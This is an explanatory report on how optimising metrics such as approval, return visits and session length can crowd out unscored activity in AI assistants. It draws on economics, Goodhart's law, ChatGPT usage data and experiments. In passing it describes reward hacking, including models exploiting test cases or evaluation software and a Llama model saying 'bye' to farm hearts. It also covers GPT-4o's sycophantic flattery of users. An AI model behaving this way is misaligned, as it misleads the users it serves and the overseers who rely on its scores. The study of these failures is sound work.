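Questions also make extra work for users, and Zhang and colleagues account for this by favouring the direct answer in a tie. If 95 of every 100 people who ask about football mean American football, asking which kind they mean makes all 100 write another message for the sake of five. Someone who asks how to convert one data type to another in a programming language usually just wants the code. Metrics can also give questions too much credit. A clarifying question adds a message, so a metric that counts messages may reward it whether or not it was useful. Cursor's Composer at one point learned to ask questions to avoid a penalty.

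### Familiar ideas win

An unusual idea can lose points even if raters have nothing against it, as long as they like familiar ones slightly more. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to favour replies a model was already likely to write before any preference training, even among equally correct replies. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, because a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly will reproduce the bias.

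A slight preference can have a large effect once a developer trains on it. Preference training commonly raises a model's reward while limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. If two replies are equally good, and raters give a small bonus for familiarity that grows with the logarithm of a reply's starting probability, the trained model will write reply $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

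Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability at the start, $\alpha$ is the strength of raters' preference for the familiar, and $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a model suggests the obvious idea 80% of the time and an equally good but rarer one 20% of the time. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 94% to 6%. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the split becomes 98.5% to 1.5%. The same preference therefore makes the rarer idea even less likely when training holds the model less strongly to its starting point.

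Studies of trained models show a loss of variety that fits this account. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu, who traced the loss to preference training and found that the earlier stage of learning from example replies preserved variety. After preference training, every answer Liu sampled meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. A user may want that consistency for a factual question, but it would be more worrying for a request for ten ways to spend a free year.

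A rating of a single reply can't detect this kind of loss. A person who gets a good idea for a story will rate it highly even if the assistant has given the same idea to a thousand others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites Doshi and Hauser (2024), who found that help from generative AI can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Approval signals would record an improvement in such a case, because each writer has a reason to be pleased.

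Sameness has sources besides raters' tastes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one cliché, stories featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the training data of an open model. It also cites work finding that originality varied more with the prompt than with the model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, models can also have the opposite fault and produce more varied text than the human writing they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

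Preference training may also leave a model able to produce rarer ideas. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to recover some variety without retraining. For example, a user who wants a joke about coffee asks for five, with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can also change the training. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) lists several methods, including rewarding variety directly and favouring replies that are rare but good.

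Most unusual ideas are unusual because they aren't good. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that too much variety produces random, unhelpful replies. A user who wants a recipe for tonight's dinner may be right to give a thumbs-down to one that calls for sardines and custard, and a developer who rewarded rarity alone would get more recipes like it.

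## When does rewarding one activity reduce another?

Some scoring rules penalize doubt or unusual ideas, and training on them tends to reduce both. Many other metrics simply ignore an activity. Whether that activity then shrinks or grows depends on how it interacts with the rewarded one.

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses this problem in a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the exam and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking. Either side could be right, depending on how teaching the tested skills interacts with teaching the untested ones.

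### A worker with two tasks

In a simple version of their model, a worker chooses an amount $x$ of scored work and an amount $y$ of unscored work to maximise

$$ax + by - \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2) - kxy$$

Here $a$ is the reward for each unit of scored work, and $b$ is the worker's unpaid benefit from each unit of unscored work, such as a teacher's satisfaction after a good discussion. The squared terms make each extra unit of work more tiring than the last. $k$, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If $k$ is positive, doing more of one task makes the other harder, and economists call the tasks substitutes. If $k$ is negative, doing more of one makes the other easier, and the tasks are complements.

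At the worker's best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly as much as it costs:

$$a = x + ky, \qquad b = y + kx$$

Solving these two equations for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{b - ka}{1 - k^2}$$

With $b$ set to 1, the amount of unscored work is:

| Reward for scored work ($a$) | Substitutes ($k = 0.5$) | No interaction ($k = 0$) | Complements ($k = -0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
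| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.67 |

When the tasks are substitutes, raising the reward from 0.5 to 2 increases scored work from 0 to 2 and reduces unscored work from 1 to 0. A manager who looked only at scored work would think the scheme was a great success. In teaching, basic skills and discussion could be substitutes, because the school day has a fixed number of hours, or complements, because children who read fluently are easier to teach to argue.

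The formula also covers activities that a metric counts as faults. If the metric deducts $c$ points for each unit of $y$, then $b - c$ replaces $b$, and $y$ falls even when the tasks don't interact.

An employer who can't measure the unscored work can protect it only by changing the reward for the scored work. If a unit of either task is worth 2 to the employer, and we ignore the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain, the reward that maximises the value of all the work minus its cost to the worker is $2 - 2k$. This reward is 2 if the tasks don't interact ($k = 0$), 1 if $k = 0.5$, and 3 if $k = -0.5$. So the employer should reward scored work below its value when it displaces other valuable work, and above its value when it helps that other work.

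Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward can be zero. In their example, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will work up to a point for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to neglect everything else, so if the job is worthless without care, the client should offer no bonus. This extreme result depends on the contractor being indifferent between the tasks, because a contractor who took some pride in careful work would not abandon it for a tiny bonus.

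### Chicago's schools

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) studies what happened when Chicago attached greater consequences to test scores. From 1996–97, students in grades three, six and eight had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a grade. Schools went on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and their staff could lose their jobs if results didn't improve. Some grades also took tests in science and social studies, but these had no such consequences.

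Scores in grades four and eight rose in all four subjects, but more in maths (0.234 standard deviations) and reading (0.172) than in science (0.075) and social studies (0.050). Jacob concludes that schools shifted resources towards the subjects that counted, particularly for weaker students. In science, students who had previously scored below the 10th percentile gained about 0.08 standard deviations less than students in the top half, while in maths and reading the difference was small. We would expect this pattern if schools gave their weakest students extra maths and reading at the expense of science.

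Even so, the study doesn't show that students learned less science than they would have without the policy. For maths and reading, Jacob checked the gains against Chicago's earlier trend and other Midwestern cities. The science and social studies estimates compare students only one or two years apart, with adjustments for their backgrounds, so they can't separate the policy's effect from a trend already under way. Better reading may also have helped students with the science test.

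Students may also have worked harder overall, which would leave more effort for every subject. On the reading exam, the share of correct answers rose by 6.7 percentage points in the last fifth of the questions but only 3.6 points in the first fifth. Jacob suggests that students were concentrating for longer.

The maths exam gives clearer evidence of a narrow focus. Students improved by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills, more than twice as much as on complex ones, and made no apparent progress in choosing strategies for word problems. Scores on a separate, low-stakes state exam did not jump when the policy began, but they kept rising, and Jacob acknowledges that there may have been no substantial trade-off between skills. The Chicago results are therefore good evidence that rewards produced uneven gains, but much weaker evidence that they reduced any activity.

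### When the proxy leaves something out

The model includes $b$ because teachers would teach some things well without a bonus. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers software that has no such motive and optimises only the proxy it is given.

In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. The person always wants more of each attribute, and increasing any attribute uses up some limited resource. They prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the software could reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resource to raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

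The paper's example is a system that recommends posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the community's well-being, but includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The total value is the sum of the four attributes. The user's attention and the space on the screen are limited, and the example represents this limit by requiring that the squares of the attributes add up to no more than 100.

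Suppose the system starts with invented values of 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system optimises the proxy, all four values could reach 5, for a total of 20. If it continues, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 0 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 14.1. A company that checked halfway, when the total was 20, would find that the proxy was working well.

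Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that optimising an incomplete proxy can eventually push the person's utility below any given level. This requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough. It also requires compactness, which roughly means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, so gains in the scored attributes can't keep making up for losses elsewhere.

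These assumptions fit some unscored activities better than others. An assistant can't ask fewer than zero questions, so the harm from losing its questions has a limit, whereas a user's well-being could fall much further. The assumption that more of any activity uses up the resource also rules out strong complements. In the two-task model with $k = -0.5$, a worker with no interest in the unscored work ($b = 0$) would still do some of it, because it makes the scored work easier.

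A language model may also have a counterpart to $b$. Before developers train it on a metric, it has already learned to include some questions and expressions of doubt in its responses. As in preference training, developers can keep the model close to that starting point and can stop before the metric reaches its maximum.

### What is scarce when a model is trained?

A model doesn't get tired, so the multitask argument applies to training only if something else makes activities compete. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, propose computation. They assume that a model divides a fixed budget of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the developer evaluates. If the developer values aspect $i$ at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$, the model acts as if the aspect were worth

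$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i$$

if the evaluation covers it, and only $(1-\lambda)w_i$ if it doesn't. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to what the developer really wants.

For example, suppose the developer values two aspects equally, with $w_i$ and $r_i$ set to 1 and $\lambda$ to 0.5. The scored aspect then has a weight of 1 and the unscored one 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the scored aspect gets 80% of the effort, even though an even split would be best. Wang and Huang conclude that a model will always put too little effort into what its evaluation misses.

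Their conclusion depends heavily on the fixed budget, which makes every aspect of quality compete with every other. They accept that effort on a scored aspect can also improve an unscored one, but argue that this only reduces the effect. "Too little effort" means less than the ideal amount, not necessarily less than before, so training could make an assistant ask more questions and still leave it asking too few. The paper has no experiments, and computation seems unlikely to limit many of the activities at issue here, since an assistant needs very little of it to say "I'm not sure".

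Activities can compete for reasons other than limited effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) models limits on which combinations of qualities an AI system's outputs can have, and compares these limits to the interactions between a worker's tasks. Such limits could arise in several ways when training a chat assistant.

Developers sometimes deduct points for long replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training a language model after its initial training on text, describes a penalty that grows in proportion to length. Under such a penalty, a caveat or a second option competes for space with the rest of the answer. Without the penalty, a reply can include both with little loss of reward. Answering a question and adding caveats or options may therefore compete under one training setup and hardly affect each other under another.

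A user with forty minutes can finish more small tasks if the assistant asks fewer questions. Rewarding finished tasks would therefore discourage questions, whereas rewarding session length could encourage them. Quick help with routine work may also leave people more time to think, in which case tasks and reflection are complements.

**Shared weights.** The same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so a change that improves one behaviour can alter another. Let $g_x$ and $g_y$ be the gradients of the scored and unscored behaviours, which are lists of how much each behaviour changes when each weight changes. If training moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g_x$, the unscored behaviour changes by about

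$$\eta \, g_x \cdot g_y$$

If the inner product of the gradients is positive, the unscored behaviour increases along with the score, as with complements. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the unscored behaviour declines. This can happen even without a shortage of time or computation.

*Rufus-Air* reports that when the developers trained the model against a reward model on an unfiltered set of chat prompts, its unrewarded abilities noticeably deteriorated, most visibly coding. Conflicting gradients could explain this, but so could other features of the training, such as the choice of prompts.

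In training, raising the reward for scored work can also produce less of it, which the two-task model doesn't allow. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote process models, formal descriptions of how an organisation carries out its work. When 60% of the reward depended on correct syntax, a Llama model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under the baseline reward. The other qualities also got worse, because the model had collapsed into a narrow range of mostly invalid outputs. Changing the reward weights worked better with a Qwen model, though only partly. If an assistant does less of one activity, a developer therefore can't assume that it does more of what the reward encouraged, since both may have declined.

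**Selection among versions.** When a company chooses between finished versions by their score on a metric, the effect on an unscored activity depends on whether high-scoring versions tend to have more or less of it. If both the score and the activity are normally distributed across versions with a correlation of $\rho$, choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions changes the activity by an average of $1.54\rho$ standard deviations. On average, the activity falls by 0.46 standard deviations if the correlation is −0.3, rises by the same amount if it is 0.3, and stays the same if it is zero. Choosing from a hundred versions would increase the multiplier to about 2.5.

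### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A proxy can also fail without one activity displacing another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't generally be the best players. Similarly, the version of an assistant with the highest return rate in a test probably owes part of its lead to luck. Its return rate will then probably be lower after release than in the test, but this can happen without any activity declining.

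In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. People who talk to an assistant for twenty minutes may get more from it than people who talk for two, but that doesn't mean five hours would be better. Similarly, in the recommender example, total value rose with the proxy at first and fell later.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Similarly, people may return to an assistant because it is useful, but reminders can bring them back without making the assistant more useful.

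In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something with different goals exploits the proxy, as Hanoi's rat breeders did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this. More recently, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing their assigned task.

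These effects often occur together and can be hard to tell apart. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore treat the four categories as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" until there is evidence of the mechanism. Suppose a company trains an assistant to increase session length, and users then explore fewer subjects. Longer sessions may have taken up the time users once spent exploring, or the training may have damaged the assistant's ability to suggest new directions. New users with narrower interests may also have arrived. To rule that out, the company would need a comparison group and a measure of exploration that doesn't depend on session length.

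## What would show proxy failure in usage data?

To show that optimising a metric crowded out exploration, deliberation or another unscored activity, a researcher would have to establish four things:

1. The company optimised the metric.
2. The metric rose.
3. The activity fell, according to a measure that doesn't depend on the metric.
4. The optimisation caused the fall.

Real crowding out could fail this demanding test because nobody collected the data. But a researcher who skips any of the four can easily blame the wrong cause.

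### Why each part is necessary

Companies record many numbers that they never act on. Suppose an assistant's sessions get longer over a summer while users ask about fewer subjects. If the company only reported session length each quarter, and never used it to train the assistant or choose between versions, rewarding session length can't explain the change. The end of the university term would be a more plausible explanation.

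To show proxy failure, the metric has to rise, because an activity can also decline when training goes wrong, as with the Llama model that wrote worse syntax when syntax earned more of the reward. The rise should be measured against what would have happened without training on the metric. If a new competitor would have cut an assistant's return rate by 10%, and training for returns limited the loss to 4%, the training worked even though the return rate fell.

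A smaller gain in an activity should not be counted as a fall. Chicago's science scores, for instance, rose, though by less than its maths scores. The measure of the activity must also be independent of the metric. Suppose users cover four subjects in a twenty-minute session, and training stretches the session to forty minutes without changing the subjects. Subjects per minute halve, from 0.2 to 0.1, even though users explore as many subjects as before.

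Causation is usually the hardest part to establish. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over value judgements and personal decisions. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These cases also got a thumbs-up more often than average. The results are a reason to worry about training on approval, but they don't show that such training caused the rise. The researchers don't attribute it to any version of the model, and they suggest that different people may have started leaving feedback, or that users may have come to trust AI more.

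### Inaccuracy, harm and displacement

A metric can be inaccurate even if no one optimises it. Researchers showed that abandoned queries were a poor measure of failure by judging the queries more carefully, without needing to know what engineers did with the metric.

To show that optimising a metric did harm, a researcher needs evidence of what changed after the company started optimising for it. An assistant trained on approval might harm a user by flattering them into a bad investment without reducing how much they ask, think or explore.

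Crowding out is the displacement of an unscored activity, and it doesn't always leave people worse off. If rewarding finished tasks displaces ten minutes of useful reflection a week but saves users three hours of paperwork, most users would accept the trade. Crowding out is a proxy failure only if the developer's target, such as overall benefit to the user, also stalls or gets worse.

### Why a falling share proves little

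Public data on assistants often report each activity as a share of all use, and that share can fall without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 100 early users each send 100 messages a month, 20 of them reflective. Then 200 newcomers join, each sending 100 messages a month, 5 of them reflective. The reflective share falls from 20% (2,000 of 10,000 messages) to 10% (3,000 of 30,000), even though the number of reflective messages has risen by 50%.

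A researcher who can tell the groups apart can split the change in the overall share, $\Delta S$, into two sums:

$$\Delta S = \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta s_g + \sum_g \bar{s}_g\,\Delta w_g$$

Here $s_g$ is the reflective share of group $g$'s messages, $w_g$ is the group's share of all messages, $\Delta$ is the change between two dates, and a bar means the average of the two. The first sum is the effect of changes within groups, and the second is the effect of the changing mix. In the example, the early users' share of all messages falls from 1 to 1/3 and the newcomers' share rises from 0 to 2/3. If we assume that the newcomers would always have spent 5% of their use on reflection, the first sum is zero and the second is

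$$0.20 \times \left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 0.05 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.10$$

which is the whole fall.

Even within a group, a falling share doesn't show that the activity declined. If an early user who sends 100 messages a month, 20 of them reflective, starts sending another 100 asking for recipes, the reflective share falls from 20% to 10% even though the number of reflective messages stays the same.

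Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the work-related share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025, while the number of work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day. They attribute the falling share mainly to changes within groups of users who signed up at the same time, not to the arrival of new users. Someone who saw only the shares might have concluded that leisure was crowding out work.

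### How the mix of ChatGPT requests has changed

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), published on 26 October, covers ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026 on plans that individuals usually manage themselves. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The shares below come from the accompanying files, as reported in Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026). The last row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

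| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Self-expression, other and unknown | 7.6% | 16.9% |

At first sight, these figures are the opposite of what we would expect if finished tasks were crowding out reflection. Writing and technical help, which often end in a usable product, made up a smaller share of messages, while the share of everything else, including self-expression, more than doubled. The share of messages related to work also fell, from 51.6% to 32.2%.

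OpenAI's usage categories are too broad to show whether proxy failure is happening. The data dictionary for the first Signals release groups relationships and personal reflection with greetings, chitchat, games and role play under self-expression. That category could grow just because more people greet ChatGPT, and the classifier could label a conversation about leaving a job as practical advice instead. OpenAI also sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, but "asking" includes both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about how to choose a health plan. The share of asking messages could stay the same even if users replaced questions about difficult decisions with trivia.

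Some activities may have moved elsewhere. When technical help declined in the earlier data, Chatterji and colleagues suggested that people might be programming with other tools, including coding agents such as Codex. A programmer who switched from ChatGPT to Codex would disappear from these figures even if they wrote as much code as before.

The users changed as well. According to Rijo, people aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 but 30.6% in September 2026, and the share from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%. The same shifts in topics appear in most of the roughly 150 countries covered, so a changing mix of countries probably isn't the main explanation. But the files don't divide messages by when users signed up, so outsiders can't tell whether the shifts came from new users or from existing users changing their habits.

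OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows users from the date they signed up. After six months, they sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the count of tasks is cumulative, so it can't show whether an activity has declined. If someone used ChatGPT to think through a decision in the first month and never did so again, that use would still be included in their total.

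Even the size of the shifts is uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues found that seeking information grew from 14% to 24% of use in the year from July 2024. Search Engine Journal reports that Signals, which uses the same instructions for classifying messages, shows a smaller rise, from 16.7% to 18.3%, by June 2025. The 8.4-point difference between these increases is larger than the change in the table for practical guidance, seeking information or multimedia. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that the 2025 paper took one message from each sampled conversation, which gives a single question as much weight as a long discussion. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI also revised the figures for earlier months in the October release and adds random noise to protect users' privacy.

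The Signals figures don't show which metrics OpenAI optimised or when. Even if the categories were perfect, the figures would show that use had changed but not whether optimising a metric caused the change.

### Experiments

An A/B test can show whether optimising a metric affects activities it doesn't score, if the company measures those activities too. Meta already runs A/B tests on chatbots tuned for engagement, so it may only need to add the extra measurement. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant in the same way, except that only one is rewarded for return visits. It then compares return rates and how many subjects people explore. If the versions also had different underlying models, the test would show the effect of releasing one instead of the other, but it couldn't isolate the effect of rewarding return visits.

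The changing mix of active users can mislead researchers even in a randomised test. Suppose the company assigns 1,000 people to each version. With the ordinary version, 400 stay active and have 5 reflective conversations each, making 2,000 in total. With the version trained for returns, a similar 400 do the same, and another 200 stay and have 1 reflective conversation each, making 2,200 in total. Reflective conversations per active user fall from 5 to about 3.7, even though better retention has produced more of them. To avoid this mistake, the company should divide by everyone it assigned to each version, including those who left, which gives averages of 2.0 and 2.2.

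A week-long test would miss slow changes, such as users gradually bringing fewer decisions to the assistant. A company can look for these with a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get a change for months or years. But if the company leaves that group on an old version, the comparison will measure the combined effect of every update since. To isolate the effect of one metric, the company would have to maintain two assistants, updating both but leaving that metric out of the training for one, which is expensive.

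A rollback, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025, is an easier but rougher natural experiment. If an activity fell when a company released an update and recovered when the company withdrew it, a gradual trend would be an unlikely explanation. But a rollback usually reaches everyone at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group, and it reverses all the update's changes together. It may also follow bad publicity, which could affect how people use the assistant.

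### Measuring the activity

All these designs need a measure of the unscored activity. Automated classification can provide one for millions of conversations, but its errors matter much more when the activity is rare. Suppose 2% of conversations are reflective, and a classifier finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 2.6% of all conversations. If reflection then halves, it will flag about 1.8%, so a fall of 50% will look like a fall of 31%. A change in the assistant's style could also alter the error rates and create a false trend. The company can check for this by having people classify a random sample of conversations from each period, with users' permission.

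Classifiers can't detect what happened after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because users' values and actions are often missing from the transcript. Privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't track users over time.

Surveys linked to logs can fill some of these gaps. A researcher could ask users three months later whether they had left the job and how they felt about it, then compare the answers with the conversations. The market-research company MFour says it already links consenting users' ChatGPT conversations to their purchases, the places they visit and their survey answers. It sells the data to brands, but a similar panel could study decisions or learning. People who agree to this much tracking may not be typical, and users may misremember how much a conversation helped. Without random assignment, researchers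 would also struggle to tell whether the assistant changed people's behaviour or people with different problems used it differently. The strongest design would therefore survey everyone in a long-running A/B test, including people who had stopped using the assistant.

Outsiders can do some of this work. They can send the same prompts to successive versions of an assistant, as long as those versions remain available, and count how often each asks a question or expresses doubt. They can also recruit volunteers and assign them to different assistants. But they normally can't find out what a company rewarded in training, which users received which version, or how a particular user's habits changed. The dictionary for the first Signals release lists only shares and rankings. An outsider who sees a topic's share fall therefore can't tell whether people sent fewer messages about it, unless OpenAI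 also publishes message totals, as it did in the 2025 paper.

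## What happened when user approval was used to train or choose assistants?

Outsiders normally can't see what a company rewarded in training, but OpenAI and Meta have described what happened when they trained assistants on users' approval. OpenAI's case is better known because the company released the assistant to all ChatGPT users, but Meta's is more informative, since its researchers compared versions that differed only in how much training rewarded approval.

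### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback. The feedback change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

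Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference 0.6 points towards the flattering reply. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores 0.4 points higher. With both, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. Removing either change would put the candid reply ahead again, so blaming only one would be misleading.

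OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the test results, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

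The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune (2025) reported that users flooded social media with examples. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

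Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reporters at *The New York Times*, found that return rates influenced this launch, which neither of OpenAI's accounts says. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* draws on their interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Four employees said that users reacted better to HH, the internal name for the version that won the A/B tests, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to the article, staff concluded after the failed launch that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

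OpenAI clearly optimised for approval, since it used ratings in training and users' reactions in choosing what to launch. Approval probably rose, but OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference or the number of users in the A/B tests. ChatGPT seems to have disagreed with users less. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. But OpenAI didn't publish how often the old and new versions disagreed with users, and it had no launch test to measure this.

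Causation is the hardest part of the four-part test to establish here. OpenAI published no comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs reward, and the rollback reversed all the changes together. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, known as GG, was one of those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already called "too sycophant-y". The thumbs reward may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency, which is also how OpenAI describes it. The case is good evidence that a company can choose a sycophantic version because users approve of it, but weaker evidence that rewarding thumbs-up ratings made that version sycophantic.

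### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of rewarding approval by training three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on one reward. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. The third reward, the predicted probability that a reply would get a heart, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

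| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending in a follow-up question | Baseline | About half the baseline | About half the baseline |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Training on predicted hearts increased the number of hearts users gave by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). The increase was greatest in role play, relationship support and casual chat. The confidence intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

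The model also learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye, which did not make it more useful. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In another of the researchers' examples, a user greeted the assistant, and the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart said how nice it had been to chat and wished the user a wonderful day.

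The loss of questions was harder to notice. The researchers saw visible gaming only with the larger weight, but even with the smaller one the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, two replies to a user having a bad day were both sympathetic, but one ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the other offered a list of resources. The reply with the list had the higher predicted chance of a heart. The heart-trained models still had room for questions, since the average length of replies changed by no more than 2%.

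The experiment passes all four parts of the test for follow-up questions. Meta's researchers trained the model to earn hearts, it earned more of them, and a separate count showed that it asked fewer questions. Because the versions were otherwise trained identically, the heart reward is the only plausible cause. It is less clear how much users lost. The researchers counted any question at the end of a reply, including ones like "How can I help you further?", which many people would be glad to do without. They didn't report how many of the missing questions would have helped someone think.

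The paper says that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but percentages of this score mean little, because its zero point is arbitrary. The differences are easier to interpret. The researchers trained the helpfulness model with the Bradley-Terry method, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator would prefer one reply to the other. If the reported scores are on that scale, the largest difference, 0.25 points, corresponds to a chance of

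$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.56$$

Annotators would then prefer the reply from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time, which is a modest advantage.

Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but that helpfulness still fell when hearts took up more of the limited training. Activities can therefore compete for a limited amount of training even when they don't otherwise conflict.

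The assistant may also have become worse at correcting users' mistakes, but the researchers didn't measure this. Their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, so being accurate would have added little to the score of a reply that corrected a user. The model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

### Ratings of worrying conversations with Claude

Whereas Meta's researchers studied how a reward changed the assistant, Sharma and colleagues looked at how users had rated conversations that could weaken their judgement. To find out how common such conversations were, they analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, one each for distorted beliefs, delegated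 moral judgements and delegated personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development.

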